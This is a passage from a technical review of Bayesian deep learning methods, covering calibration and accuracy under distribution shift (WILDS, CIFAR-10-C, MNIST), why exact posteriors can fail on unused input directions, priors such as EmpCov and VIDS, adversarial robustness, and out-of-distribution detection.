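The single network lost 23.6 points of accuracy but only 6.4 points of confidence. The ensemble lost 21.1 points of accuracy and 13.3 of confidence, and MultiSWAG, which averages over several SWAG models, lost 21.2 and 19.5. This is good evidence that averaging can make a model's confidence respond to unfamiliar damage, and that it responds more when the average covers the regions around several solutions.

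A method can respond strongly to damaged images and still be poorly calibrated. MultiSWAG's confidence followed its accuracy closely but stayed about eight to twelve points too low. SWAG was almost perfectly calibrated under the heaviest damage, partly because it had started out underconfident. Someone who chose a method by its ECE on undamaged images would have picked Monte Carlo dropout, whose error rose from 0.8 points on those images to 14.1 under the heaviest damage.

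Some of these larger falls in confidence may occur simply because the initial probabilities were less extreme. A probability near 100% barely moves when the underlying score changes, while a more moderate one moves further. In the hospital example, the fall in scores reduced the original confidence by about three percentage points and the scaled confidence by four. Seligmann and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, so we cannot tell from their results how much of SWAG's response a single network with less extreme probabilities would have shown.

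In the same experiment, closeness to HMC, the reference for the true posterior, was not enough to make predictions accurate. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout gave predicted probabilities closer to HMC's than the deep ensemble did at every level of damage. This counts against the claim that ensembles approximate the posterior best, although the ensemble agreed with HMC's most probable class more often than SWAG did. Under the heaviest damage, an ensemble of networks trained with iVON, a variant of mean-field variational inference, matched HMC most closely, but its accuracy was 65.7%, lower than the single network's. Critics doubt, however, that these HMC samples represent the posterior faithfully.

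### Shifts between real places and times

*WILDS*, the collection that includes the tumour patches from five hospitals, is a more realistic test than artificially damaged data. Seligmann and colleagues ran their full comparison on six of its ten datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images of Africa | Country |
| iWildCam | Identify one of 182 species in a camera-trap photograph | Camera location |
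| FMoW | Identify one of 62 types of building or land use from a satellite image | Year, with separate scores for each world region |
| RxRx1 | Identify one of 1,139 genetic treatments from an image of cells | Experimental batch |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic group mentioned |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer |

For every dataset except PovertyMap, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning that they continued training it on the new task. Many developers now do this because training from scratch costs too much.

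The networks that Koh and colleagues tested on tumour patches lost much of their accuracy at an unseen hospital. These networks use batch normalisation, which normally rescales values with averages recorded during training, and those averages no longer fit when the slides look different. When Seligmann and colleagues used averages from the current batch of patches instead, the gap between familiar and unseen hospitals disappeared, so they left the tumour patches out of their full comparison. Most of the drop therefore came from a fixable part of the network's design, not from having too little data to choose between plausible models. The fix requires patches from the new hospital to arrive in batches.

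The next table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, on the three image classification tasks. The FMoW figures are for the region where each model was least accurate.

| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 8.3 | 26.2 |
| SWAG | 73.3 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 50.1 | 8.6 | 30.1 |
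| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4 | 5.3 | 21.2 | 59.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 71.8 | 9.7 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2 | 1.9 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2 | 3.3 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Ensembles did best overall. On iWildCam, they also helped with rare animals, which matter most to the researchers who use wildlife cameras. On a score that weights every species equally, the single network got 0.280, the deep ensemble 0.312 and MultiSWAG 0.337. In most cases, making each member of an ensemble Bayesian improved the results only slightly further.

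A model can improve a lot on its baseline and still be too overconfident to rely on. In its worst region on FMoW, the ensemble averaged 61% confidence but only 34% accuracy, even though it had halved the single network's error.

A model can also have a low calibration error while making useless predictions. On RxRx1, last-layer iVON had an ECE of 0.9 points because it was almost never confident and was right only 0.3% of the time. Last-layer variational inference was better calibrated than the ensemble on the same task, but less than a third as accurate.

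On RxRx1, the ensemble was 15.6% accurate on familiar experimental batches, against 10.5% for the single network, and 12.2% accurate on new batches, against 8.3%. Its relative advantage was 49% on familiar batches and 47% on new ones, so it did not grow with the shift. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles improve predictions on shifted data about as much as their performance on familiar data would suggest. The same check is impossible for most of the iWildCam ensembles, because their published results for familiar cameras nearly repeat those for new cameras, apparently by mistake.

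The PovertyMap task is to predict a number rather than a class, so a calibrated model's 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The average gap between the stated and actual percentages was 38 points for a single network, 28 for a deep ensemble and 21 for Rank-1 variational inference, which combines several components within one network. Differences in predictive accuracy were too noisy to rank the methods.

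All the PovertyMap models were overconfident, and the experiment's assumption about noise explains much of this. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise's standard deviation at 0.1, the value the single network had reached during training. That network's typical error was about 0.52 in new countries and 0.42 in familiar ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, its 95% interval would contain the true value about 30% of the time in new countries and 36% in familiar ones. The intervals were far too narrow even before any shift, and averaging over weights only partly corrected for the understated noise.

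### Fine-tuned language models change the order

Ensembles lost almost all of their advantage on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a compact pretrained transformer language model. For CivilComments, the table gives each method's accuracy and ECE on the demographic group where it was least accurate, and its ECE over all comments. For Amazon, the table gives accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile and ECE over all new reviewers.

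| Method | CivilComments accuracy, worst group | CivilComments ECE, worst group | CivilComments ECE, all comments | Amazon accuracy | Amazon ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0 | 35.3 | 1.2 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9 | 34.9 | 1.0 | 45.3 | 5.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6 | 41.7 | 0.7 | 44.7 | 2.0 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 45.5 | 6.7 |
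| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 52.7 | 15.4 |

On CivilComments, the single network was almost perfectly calibrated on average, but in its worst group it was wrong more than half the time while its average confidence was 77%.

SWAG's calibration error was much lower in that group because it was less confident about all comments. Its average confidence was 73% over all comments, where it was 88% accurate, and 63% in the worst group, where it was 45% accurate. Its confidence fell by nine points, less than the single network's fall of about 15. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, SWAG's confidence had responded more strongly than the single network's.

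Variational inference was the most accurate method on both text tasks and took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On Amazon, it raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.0% for familiar reviewers and from 65.5% to 69.5% for new ones. The gain was at least as large without the shift, so it seems to come from the training method rather than from better uncertainty on unfamiliar data. The method was also more overconfident than the single network. Seligmann and colleagues tried weaker weight decay on the ordinary network and last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG, but none of these was as accurate as variational inference. The cause of its advantage remains unclear.

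Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles stopped helping because all the members began from the same pretrained weights and ended up at nearly the same solution. If members start out identical in whatever the data leave undetermined, their predictions will differ little. But the image ensembles also shared their pretrained weights, apart from a new random last layer, and they improved substantially. The number of training steps was similar too, with 97,000 on iWildCam and 84,000 on CivilComments. The text networks used smaller steps, though, so their members may have moved less far apart.

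A direct test would be to build an ensemble from separately pretrained language models. If its members disagreed usefully, the shared starting point would be the cause of the failure; if not, the cause would more likely be the tasks or the architecture. Seligmann and colleagues accept that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tested.

### Conflicting results for the Laplace approximation

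Daxberger and colleagues reported more favourable results for the last-layer Laplace approximation. They applied it to already trained networks for five *WILDS* datasets: the tumour patches, FMoW, CivilComments, Amazon and PovertyMap. It was much better calibrated than the MAP networks and competitive with temperature scaling and deep ensembles, especially on the shifted data.

In the later comparison, Laplace improved calibration on iWildCam, had almost no effect on it in the two text tasks, and worsened both accuracy and calibration on FMoW. The two groups computed its predictions differently. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a formula that averages over the weights directly, whereas Seligmann and colleagues drew ten random settings of the weights to treat all methods alike. More draws raised accuracy on RxRx1 from 1.0% to 6.1%, but on FMoW even 1,000 draws raised it only to 24.3%, well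 below the single network's 31.0%. Seligmann and colleagues attribute the better earlier results mainly to the networks used, which the creators of *WILDS* had already trained. Running both calculations on the same networks would show whether the calculation or the networks explain the difference.

Temperature scaling did about as well as the posterior over the last layer on these natural shifts, though ensembles had clearly outperformed it on heavily damaged images. It needs only one extra number and no change to the network, so if its result here holds up, better calibration is a weak reason to prefer a Bayesian last layer on shifts of this size. A posterior could still be useful if it identified which individual predictions to distrust, which average calibration does not measure.

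In tests on damaged CIFAR-10 images and rotated digits, Daxberger and colleagues also found that the version of the Laplace approximation that was best calibrated on altered images was slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ones. A developer must therefore decide how much shift to expect before choosing a version, and can't determine this from the training data.

More recent evidence has done little to settle how the methods rank. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh, 2026) applied mean-field variational inference to a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes regardless of how they are rotated. The Bayesian version outperformed the ordinary one by up to 6.17% when the researchers added random noise to the shapes. Accuracy was also about 4% higher on the 84% of the test set selected using its uncertainty estimates. The reported comparison is with an ordinary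 network, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble or temperature scaling would have done as well.

Two of the 2019 findings have held up on real shifts and fine-tuned networks. Calibration usually worsens away from the training data, and good average calibration can hide large errors. The advantage of ensembles has held up for image networks but not for DistilBERT, the only pretrained language model in these comparisons. DistilBERT is much smaller than current language models, so ensembles are worth testing again at larger scale before assuming that the reversal holds there.

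### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker chooses the input to confuse the classifier, unlike a new hospital whose stain happens to differ. The attacker can look for a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model confidently wrong. Average performance on natural shifts is weak evidence about such cases, because the attacker needs only one input that works.

Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason to expect protection from Bayesian averaging. Many attacks rely on the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which indicates how to change the input so that the prediction gets worse. Because the models in a posterior differ away from the training data, their gradients can point in different directions. Carbone and colleagues proved that these gradients cancel on average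 in the limit of unlimited data and extremely large networks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] \to 0$$

Here *L* is the loss on input *x* for weights *w*, and the average is over the exact posterior. The averaged gradient would then give an attacker no useful direction to follow. Experiments with HMC and variational inference on small images of digits and clothing supported the theory.

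Real networks are finite and their posteriors are approximate, so the cancellation in the theorem may be incomplete. A zero gradient also means only that the loss is flat at that input, and a harmful input may still exist nearby. A network can therefore resist attacks that follow the gradient without being robust to every small change.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-tested claims that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They examined label prediction, the use of uncertainty to detect altered inputs, and the detection of inputs from new classes. The networks, including those trained with HMC, were highly vulnerable on all three tasks, even to fairly simple attacks. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had reported robustness. Developers therefore cannot count on the theorem's protection in the networks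 they actually train, although these results do not refute the theorem in its limit.

### What a decisive benchmark would contain

A fair comparison would give every method the same architecture, pretrained weights and amount of tuning. It would include temperature scaling and a single larger network that uses as much compute as the ensemble. If either matched the Bayesian methods, the benefit would not depend on keeping several models. For language models, it would need ensembles with both shared and separate pretraining, at several sizes.

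The data should contain natural shifts of different strengths, with enough labels to measure accuracy after each one. Some of those labels should be used to train a second model at the new location, which would show whether the new data are simply harder to predict. Developers would have to fix every setting before seeing any shifted data, because testing a method on the same shift used to choose its prior or temperature doesn't show how well it handles an unexpected one.

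Researchers should report accuracy, negative log-likelihood and signed calibration error for each result, on average and for the worst group. They should also report how far confidence falls as accuracy falls, so that a method cannot score well by being unsure of everything. A practical measure would be the error rate among the predictions a user accepts at a threshold chosen on unshifted data, together with the share of cases sent to a human.

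Attacks need a separate evaluation track, in which the attacker knows the method and can target the uncertainty estimate as well as the predicted label. Averaging results over natural and attacked inputs would hide the failures that an attacker looks for.

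## Why more exact inference can predict worse under covariate shift

HMC was more accurate than a deep ensemble on undamaged photographs but less accurate on damaged ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that averaging over models matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC also did better on film reviews and was slightly better at OOD detection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, HMC's AUROC was 0.857 against CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 against images of house numbers, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both.

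The table gives each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over all kinds and levels of damage. The last column gives the total variation distance between each method's predictions and HMC's on the damaged images, where 0 means identical predictions. Cyclical SGHMC is similar to SGLD but adds momentum and varies its step size in cycles.

| Method | Accuracy, undamaged | Accuracy, damaged | Distance from HMC, damaged |
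|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | – |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |

HMC lost 18.7 points of accuracy, more than any other method. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains other Bayesian methods had shown on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation. The table supports this only in part. Cyclical SGHMC, the closest to HMC, was less robust than SGLD, but the single network, the furthest from HMC, did no better than HMC.

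*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why this happens. Its starkest example is pixelation, which makes a photograph blocky but leaves it recognisable. At the strongest level, the HMC average classified 44% of images correctly and the MAP network 69%, although HMC was more than five points more accurate on undamaged images.

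Smaller networks failed in similar ways. On brightened or foggy MNIST digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP. Fully connected networks showed no such gap. Bayesian neural networks performed well on digits that were rotated, sheared, rescaled or moved sideways, so the problem depends on the kind of shift.

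Lower accuracy would matter less if the Bayesian networks had been reliably less confident where they were likely to be wrong. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, their log-likelihood and calibration error were better than MAP's on average but much worse than an ensemble's under heavy damage. Under the heaviest pixelation, the Bayesian networks did worse than MAP on both measures.

### A weight that the training data never test

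Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black, with value zero, in every training image. Let *w*₂ be a weight that multiplies such a pixel and *w*₁ stand for all the other weights. Since *w*₂ always multiplies zero, the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the two as independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_1, w_2 \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w_1)\, p(w_1)\, p(w_2) \propto p(w_1 \mid D)\, p(w_2)$$

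The posterior of *w*₂ equals its prior, however many images the network is trained on. Each sample from the posterior therefore contains a random value of *w*₂. The MAP solution sets *w*₂ to its most probable value, which is zero under the usual priors.

Consider one hidden unit with output relu(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂), where *x*₂ was zero throughout training. Suppose the data have fixed *w*₁ at 1, and *w*₂ still has its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At the input (1, 0), MAP and every posterior sample give 1. At (1, 3), MAP still gives 1, but the sampled units receive 1 + 3*w*₂, which is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The average output of a ReLU that receives a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation *s* is

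$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. With μ = 1 and *s* = 3, this is 0.63 + 1.13 = 1.76. In 37% of samples the input is negative, and the unit switches off.

| *x*₂ | MAP output | Average output | Samples with the unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.51 | 46% |

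The average rises because a ReLU cannot output less than zero, so there are no equally large negative outputs to cancel the large positive errors in some samples. Later layers were trained with a unit that output 1 for this feature. They now receive zero in some samples and several times the usual value in others.

Noise in many pixels can have the same combined effect as a seemingly extreme value of 3 in a single pixel. Izmailov and colleagues gave the weights in their MNIST networks a prior variance of 0.01, and one of their tests added noise with a standard deviation of 3. If 100 unused pixels received that noise, their combined contribution to a hidden unit would have a variance of 100 × 0.01 × 9 = 9, the same as in the example.

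Drawing more samples barely helps, because the average they approximate is wrong. On brightened digits, a fully connected Bayesian network was 22.3% accurate with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. Individual samples also predict poorly. In the earlier HMC paper, Izmailov and colleagues found that on digits with noise of standard deviation 3, an ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and an individual HMC sample only about 20%. Averaging made up for the weakness of individual samples on clean digits but not on noisy ones.

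Without the ReLU, the average output would be the mean of 1 + 3*w*₂, which is 1, the same as the MAP output. Only the spread would grow. Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian process regression likewise lose no accuracy by averaging, because their average prediction equals the MAP prediction on any input. The earlier example with two slide features was linear, and its unused prior variance was a useful warning about the new hospital. In a deep network, the same variance passes through nonlinear units and also distorts the prediction.

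### Inputs that always vary together

Inputs that are always zero are easy to find and delete. The argument also applies to any fixed linear relation among the inputs, which is much harder to notice. Suppose every training input satisfies *c* · *x* = 0 for some vector *c* of length 1. We can split a unit's weights into a part along *c* and a part perpendicular to it:

$$w \cdot x = (w \cdot c)(c \cdot x) + w_\perp \cdot x$$

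The first term is zero on all the training data, so *w* · *c* plays the role *w*₂ did before. Under a prior of independent normal weights with equal variances, the posterior distribution of *w* · *c* is the same as its prior, and its MAP estimate is zero. A constant input works the same way, because a change in its weight can be offset by a change in the unit's bias without affecting any training prediction.

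Suppose the two slide features, nuclear shape and stain shade, were equal on every training slide, and the data have fixed *w*₁ + *w*₂ at 1. The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ keeps its prior variance of 2. MAP sets both weights to one half, so the unit outputs 1 both on a training slide with features (1, 1) and on a new slide with features (3, −1). The posterior samples also all give 1 on the training slide, but on the new slide the unit's input has mean 1 and variance 8 across samples. Its average output is 1.70, and it outputs 0 in 36% of samples.

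The relation need not be exact. In a linear model with prior and noise variances of 1, *n* observations of a feature with variance *v* reduce the posterior variance of its weight to 1/(1 + *nv*). With 50,000 observations and *v* equal to one millionth, the posterior variance is 0.95, so the model has learned almost nothing about that weight. If *v* is 0.01 instead, the posterior variance is 0.002.

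Izmailov and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST by measuring the first-layer weights along the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the HMC weights almost exactly followed the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the least variation, the Bayesian average performed worse, but MAP's performance barely dropped. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

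In a convolutional network, the relevant relations are among the pixels of a small patch, since each filter processes only one patch at a time. Moving a digit sideways is harmless because the image still contains the same kinds of patches, whereas random noise creates combinations of pixel values that no training patch contained.

Small datasets leave more input directions unused, even without a shift. Fifty MNIST images span at most 50 of the 784 pixel dimensions, so the first-layer weights keep their prior along at least 734 directions. With 50 training images, a fully connected network classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly using HMC and 66.4% using MAP. With 1,000 images, both methods reached about 90%.

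The same thing can happen deeper in a network when a hidden unit outputs zero for all training inputs, so its outgoing weights have no effect on the likelihood. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that the sampled weights of intermediate layers, taken one at a time, closely match their priors. Weights can do this even when the data constrain them jointly. If data fixed the sum of 100 weights exactly and nothing else, the variance of each would fall only from 1 to 0.99. The paper finds substantial correlations among the weights and attributes the match to the many directions in which the likelihood is flat. A shift could do harm if it makes changes in those directions affect the output.

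### Why rougher approximations escape

A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, each of which gives almost no weight to the unused directions. Weight decay pushes those weights towards zero, and the usual small starting values also help. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, but that larger starting weights made them less robust to most kinds of corruption.

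SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to an ordinary training run. By the time SWAG starts recording weights, weight decay has already shrunk the unused ones, and they vary little from then on. Monte Carlo dropout starts from a network whose unused weights are near zero, so the units it keeps barely respond to the new variation in the inputs. The last-layer Laplace approximation should avoid the problem too, because it leaves the first layer at its MAP values.

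Mean-field variational inference uses an independent bell curve for each weight. It can represent a single weight that the data leave unconstrained, but not an unconstrained combination of several weights, as in the earlier slide example. For the weights attached to a pixel that is always zero, it therefore reproduces the prior, just as HMC does. The table gives accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST.

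| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% | 77.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% | 70.5% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 69.5% |

Variational inference falls between the other two under Gaussian noise, as the theory suggests. Its lead over MAP on brightened and striped digits needs another explanation.

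SWAG and an ensemble with weight decay avoid this failure by ignoring the unused direction. This protects their predictions when variation in that direction is irrelevant, but their variance gives no warning when that variation matters. In the earlier slide example, both gave a variance of zero at the new hospital.

### How much of the loss this explains

The derivation concerns the exact posterior, so doubts about whether HMC has fully converged do not affect it. The mechanism's share of the measured loss is less certain. The HMC networks were most vulnerable to noise and blur. Noise adds variation in every direction, including directions in which the training data did not vary. Blur mostly removes variation by averaging neighbouring pixels, so weights left at their prior are a less obvious cause of the losses under blur.

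Izmailov and colleagues had offered a broader explanation in the earlier paper, which was that HMC samples fit the training data less well than ordinary trained networks do, and averaging their predictions can compensate for this only when the inputs resemble the training data. To test this, they used a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior density raised to the power 1/*T* with *T* below 1. This concentrates the density on the best-fitting weights. At *T* = 0.001, HMC was about as robust to noise on MNIST as an ordinary network.

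That result also fits the explanation based on unused weights. Raising a normal prior to the power 1/*T* multiplies its variance by *T*, so cooling shrinks every unused weight. With *T* = 0.01, the weight *w*₂ in the first example would have a variance of 0.01, and the average output at (1, 3) would return to 1.00. But cooling also narrows the posterior in every other direction. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling improved predictions under some kinds of noise, worsened them on brightened and striped digits, and helped little on average across all the types of MNIST damage.

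None of several other standard priors tested, including ones with heavier tails, closed the gap to MAP on every kind of damage. If the prior treats the weights as independent, changing its shape only changes the distribution from which the unused weights are drawn.

Some shifts remove a pattern that was present in the training data instead of adding variation, and the methods ranked differently under this kind of shift. The researchers trained networks on MNIST digits with ten extra pixels that revealed the class, then tested them on digits without those pixels. Averaging over the posterior raised accuracy from 48.6% for MAP to 64.3% for Bayesian convolutional networks, but averaging over separate training runs in an ensemble raised it to 73.0%.

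Here the model class contains a good solution, as MAP's accuracy shows, but the posterior stays too broad around it. Masegosa described the opposite problem, in which every available model is wrong and the posterior becomes too certain of one of them.

### A prior that shrinks unused directions

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs did not vary. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. After centring the inputs on zero, they compute the covariance matrix Σ and set

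$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I\big)$$

α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the distribution well defined. Along a principal component with variance *v*, the prior variance is α*v* + ε, which is just ε in directions with no variation. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

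In the example with one hidden unit, ε = 0.01 gives *w*₂ a standard deviation of 0.1. At (1, 3), the average output is again 1.00, and the unit switches off in about 0.04% of samples. The standard deviation of its output falls from 2.08 to 0.30, so most of the disagreement between samples disappears along with the error. This is another example of the conflict between generalising well and staying uncertain.

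EmpCov improved accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10 it was also the only Bayesian variant to match ensembles consistently in log-likelihood and calibration error. The improvement was largest on noisy images and on images from other datasets. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the network with EmpCov remained less accurate than MAP.

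EmpCov also did little for that MNIST network on brightened or foggy digits. Adding a constant *b* to every pixel changes a filter's output by *b* times the sum of the filter's weights, which can make the ReLU's input negative everywhere. Training patches already differ in average brightness, so EmpCov barely restricts this sum. The researchers designed a second prior that keeps the sum close to zero. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but did not help with Gaussian noise.

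EmpCov also assumes that directions with more variation should have larger weights. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on different wallpapers, where the wallpaper pattern could vary more than the digit. On the digits with ten revealing pixels, those pixels were a false clue that produced some of the strongest variation in the training images, and EmpCov brought no real improvement.

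### A prior that changes with the test input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, consider almost the same situation but argue for the opposite response. In their example, a logistic regression has two input variables, one of which equals one half in every training case. The data then determine the sum of the intercept and half that variable's coefficient, but not either one separately. Because the variable's effect is unknown, Slavutsky and Blei argue that the prediction should become less certain when a new case has a different value.

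In the ordinary Bayesian formula, a test input has no effect on the distribution of the weights. Their method, VIDS (variational inference under distribution shifts), replaces the prior p(*w*) with one that depends on the training inputs and on the test input *x*\*. For two classes, it is

$$p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \;\propto\; p^*(1-p^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the weights *w* give to the first class at training input *i*, and *p*\* is the same probability at the test input. Each factor is largest when the probability is one half. The prior therefore favours weights that avoid a confident prediction, including at the new input.

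Suppose a classifier has score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and *x*₂ was zero throughout training. Neither the training labels nor the training factors involve *w*₂, so only the factor *p*\*(1 − *p*\*) restricts it. As a function of the score at *x*\*, this factor is the density of the standard logistic distribution. Under that distribution, *p*\* is uniform between 0 and 1, so the averaged prediction is one half. The table compares the methods at (1, 3) with *w*₁ fixed at 1.

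| Method | Probability of the first class | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.73 | 0 |
| Normal prior with variance 1 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| EmpCov with ε = 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.3 |
| Adaptive prior | 0.50 | 1.8 |

The adaptive prior gives a smaller spread than the ordinary one, but it centres the score on zero, so nothing the model learned about *x*₁ affects the prediction. In this idealised case, this happens for any nonzero *x*₂, even 0.001. If *x*₂ had varied a little in training, the training factors would have restricted *w*₂ as well. In an illustration by Slavutsky and Blei, test inputs close to the training data changed the prior only slightly.

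At full weight, the prior would also make the model less confident in its training labels. For a training case of the first class, the prior factor times the likelihood is *p*²(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 2/3. Slavutsky and Blei avoid this by giving the prior term in their training objective a weight between 0.001 and 0.01. At a weight of 0.005, the most probable *p* rises to 99.5%.

Computing a new posterior for every test input would be slow, so the method trains a second network to produce one. This network takes a summary of the training data and the features of the test input, and outputs a mean and variance for each weight in the last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed after ordinary training, so feature collapse can remove the new variation from the features the method uses.

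Training this second network requires examples of shifted inputs, which a developer usually lacks. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training set, since a sample of 20 cases often looks quite different from the whole set. They also penalise the network if its performance varies between samples. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will resemble the future data, provided those data fall in regions where the training set has some cases.

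The motivating example fails this condition, because resampling cases that all have the same value of a variable cannot produce a different value. The proof also requires more than 10²² samples if we divide the inputs into ten regions and allow a total difference of 0.1, whereas the experiments used 10 or 30. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

The results for VIDS are encouraging but cover a narrow range of tests. In one simulation, the training data had a gap in the middle of the input range, and VIDS was most uncertain inside that gap. Its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 for density uncertainty layers (a method that raises uncertainty where training inputs are rare), 0.034 for DUE and 0.099 for SNGP. VIDS was also the most accurate of the four methods in six experiments on damaged photographs and portraits of celebrities.

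In those six experiments, a tenth of the training images came from the group that made up most of the test set, so the shift did not introduce an unseen group. The comparisons on real data measured accuracy and prediction error, which provide little evidence of whether the uncertainty was well calibrated. They did not include deep ensembles, HMC or EmpCov.

### When the new variation matters

The choice between EmpCov and an adaptive prior depends on whether the new variation affects the correct answer. Suppose a new scanner adds speckle to slide borders that were black in training. A pathologist would ignore the speckle, and an EmpCov prior would keep it from affecting the network's predictions. An adaptive prior could make the model uncertain about every slide from that scanner, and the hospital would then have to send them all to a human.

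Suppose a model predicts the risk of a drug from patient records, and none of the training patients was pregnant. EmpCov would shrink the weight on the pregnancy variable, so the model would predict much the same risk for a pregnant patient as for a similar patient who wasn't pregnant. The drug may be far more dangerous in pregnancy, so the more uncertain prediction from an adaptive prior would be better.

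The training data look the same in both cases, because the input never varied. Someone has to specify which case applies, perhaps by listing which variables could affect the outcome and which can only be noise. A useful experiment would apply both priors to one dataset with two shifts, one that adds irrelevant noise and one in which a previously constant variable begins to affect the label. It would measure accuracy on the first shift and the share of errors each method flags on the second, with an ensemble as the baseline for both.

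## Can model uncertainty detect out-of-distribution inputs?

Ideally, the tumour classifier would flag the lymphoma slide, since neither of the labels it can assign fits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that we cannot expect any classifier trained only on familiar classes to flag such inputs, whether or not it is Bayesian.

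A classifier estimates P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each known label given the input. This probability does not measure whether *x* came from the training distribution. A blurred patch from a hospital in the training data may be ambiguous, so the model is rightly uncertain about it even though it is in-distribution. A lymphoma slide is OOD, but it may show densely packed nuclei, which the model has learned to associate with metastasis, so the model is confident about it.

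Li and colleagues produced the second kind of error with a small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks. When they showed it photographs of dogs, it classified many of them as trucks with high confidence, almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

Model uncertainty can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even though it measures unfamiliarity only indirectly, just as taking a temperature can help doctors look for infection. How much this indirectness matters in practice depends on how often models are uncertain about familiar inputs or confident about unfamiliar ones.

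### How many unfamiliar images pass

Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). They computed four scores from each model's outputs: the highest class probability, the entropy, and two that use the class scores before softmax converts them to probabilities.

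At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the highest-probability score accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average, and the other three scores also accepted more than 60%. Random guessing would have accepted 95% of them, so the scores contain some information, but they would detect unfamiliar images poorly. If 100 of every 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector using the highest-probability score at these error rates would flag about 34 of them along with 495 familiar images, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

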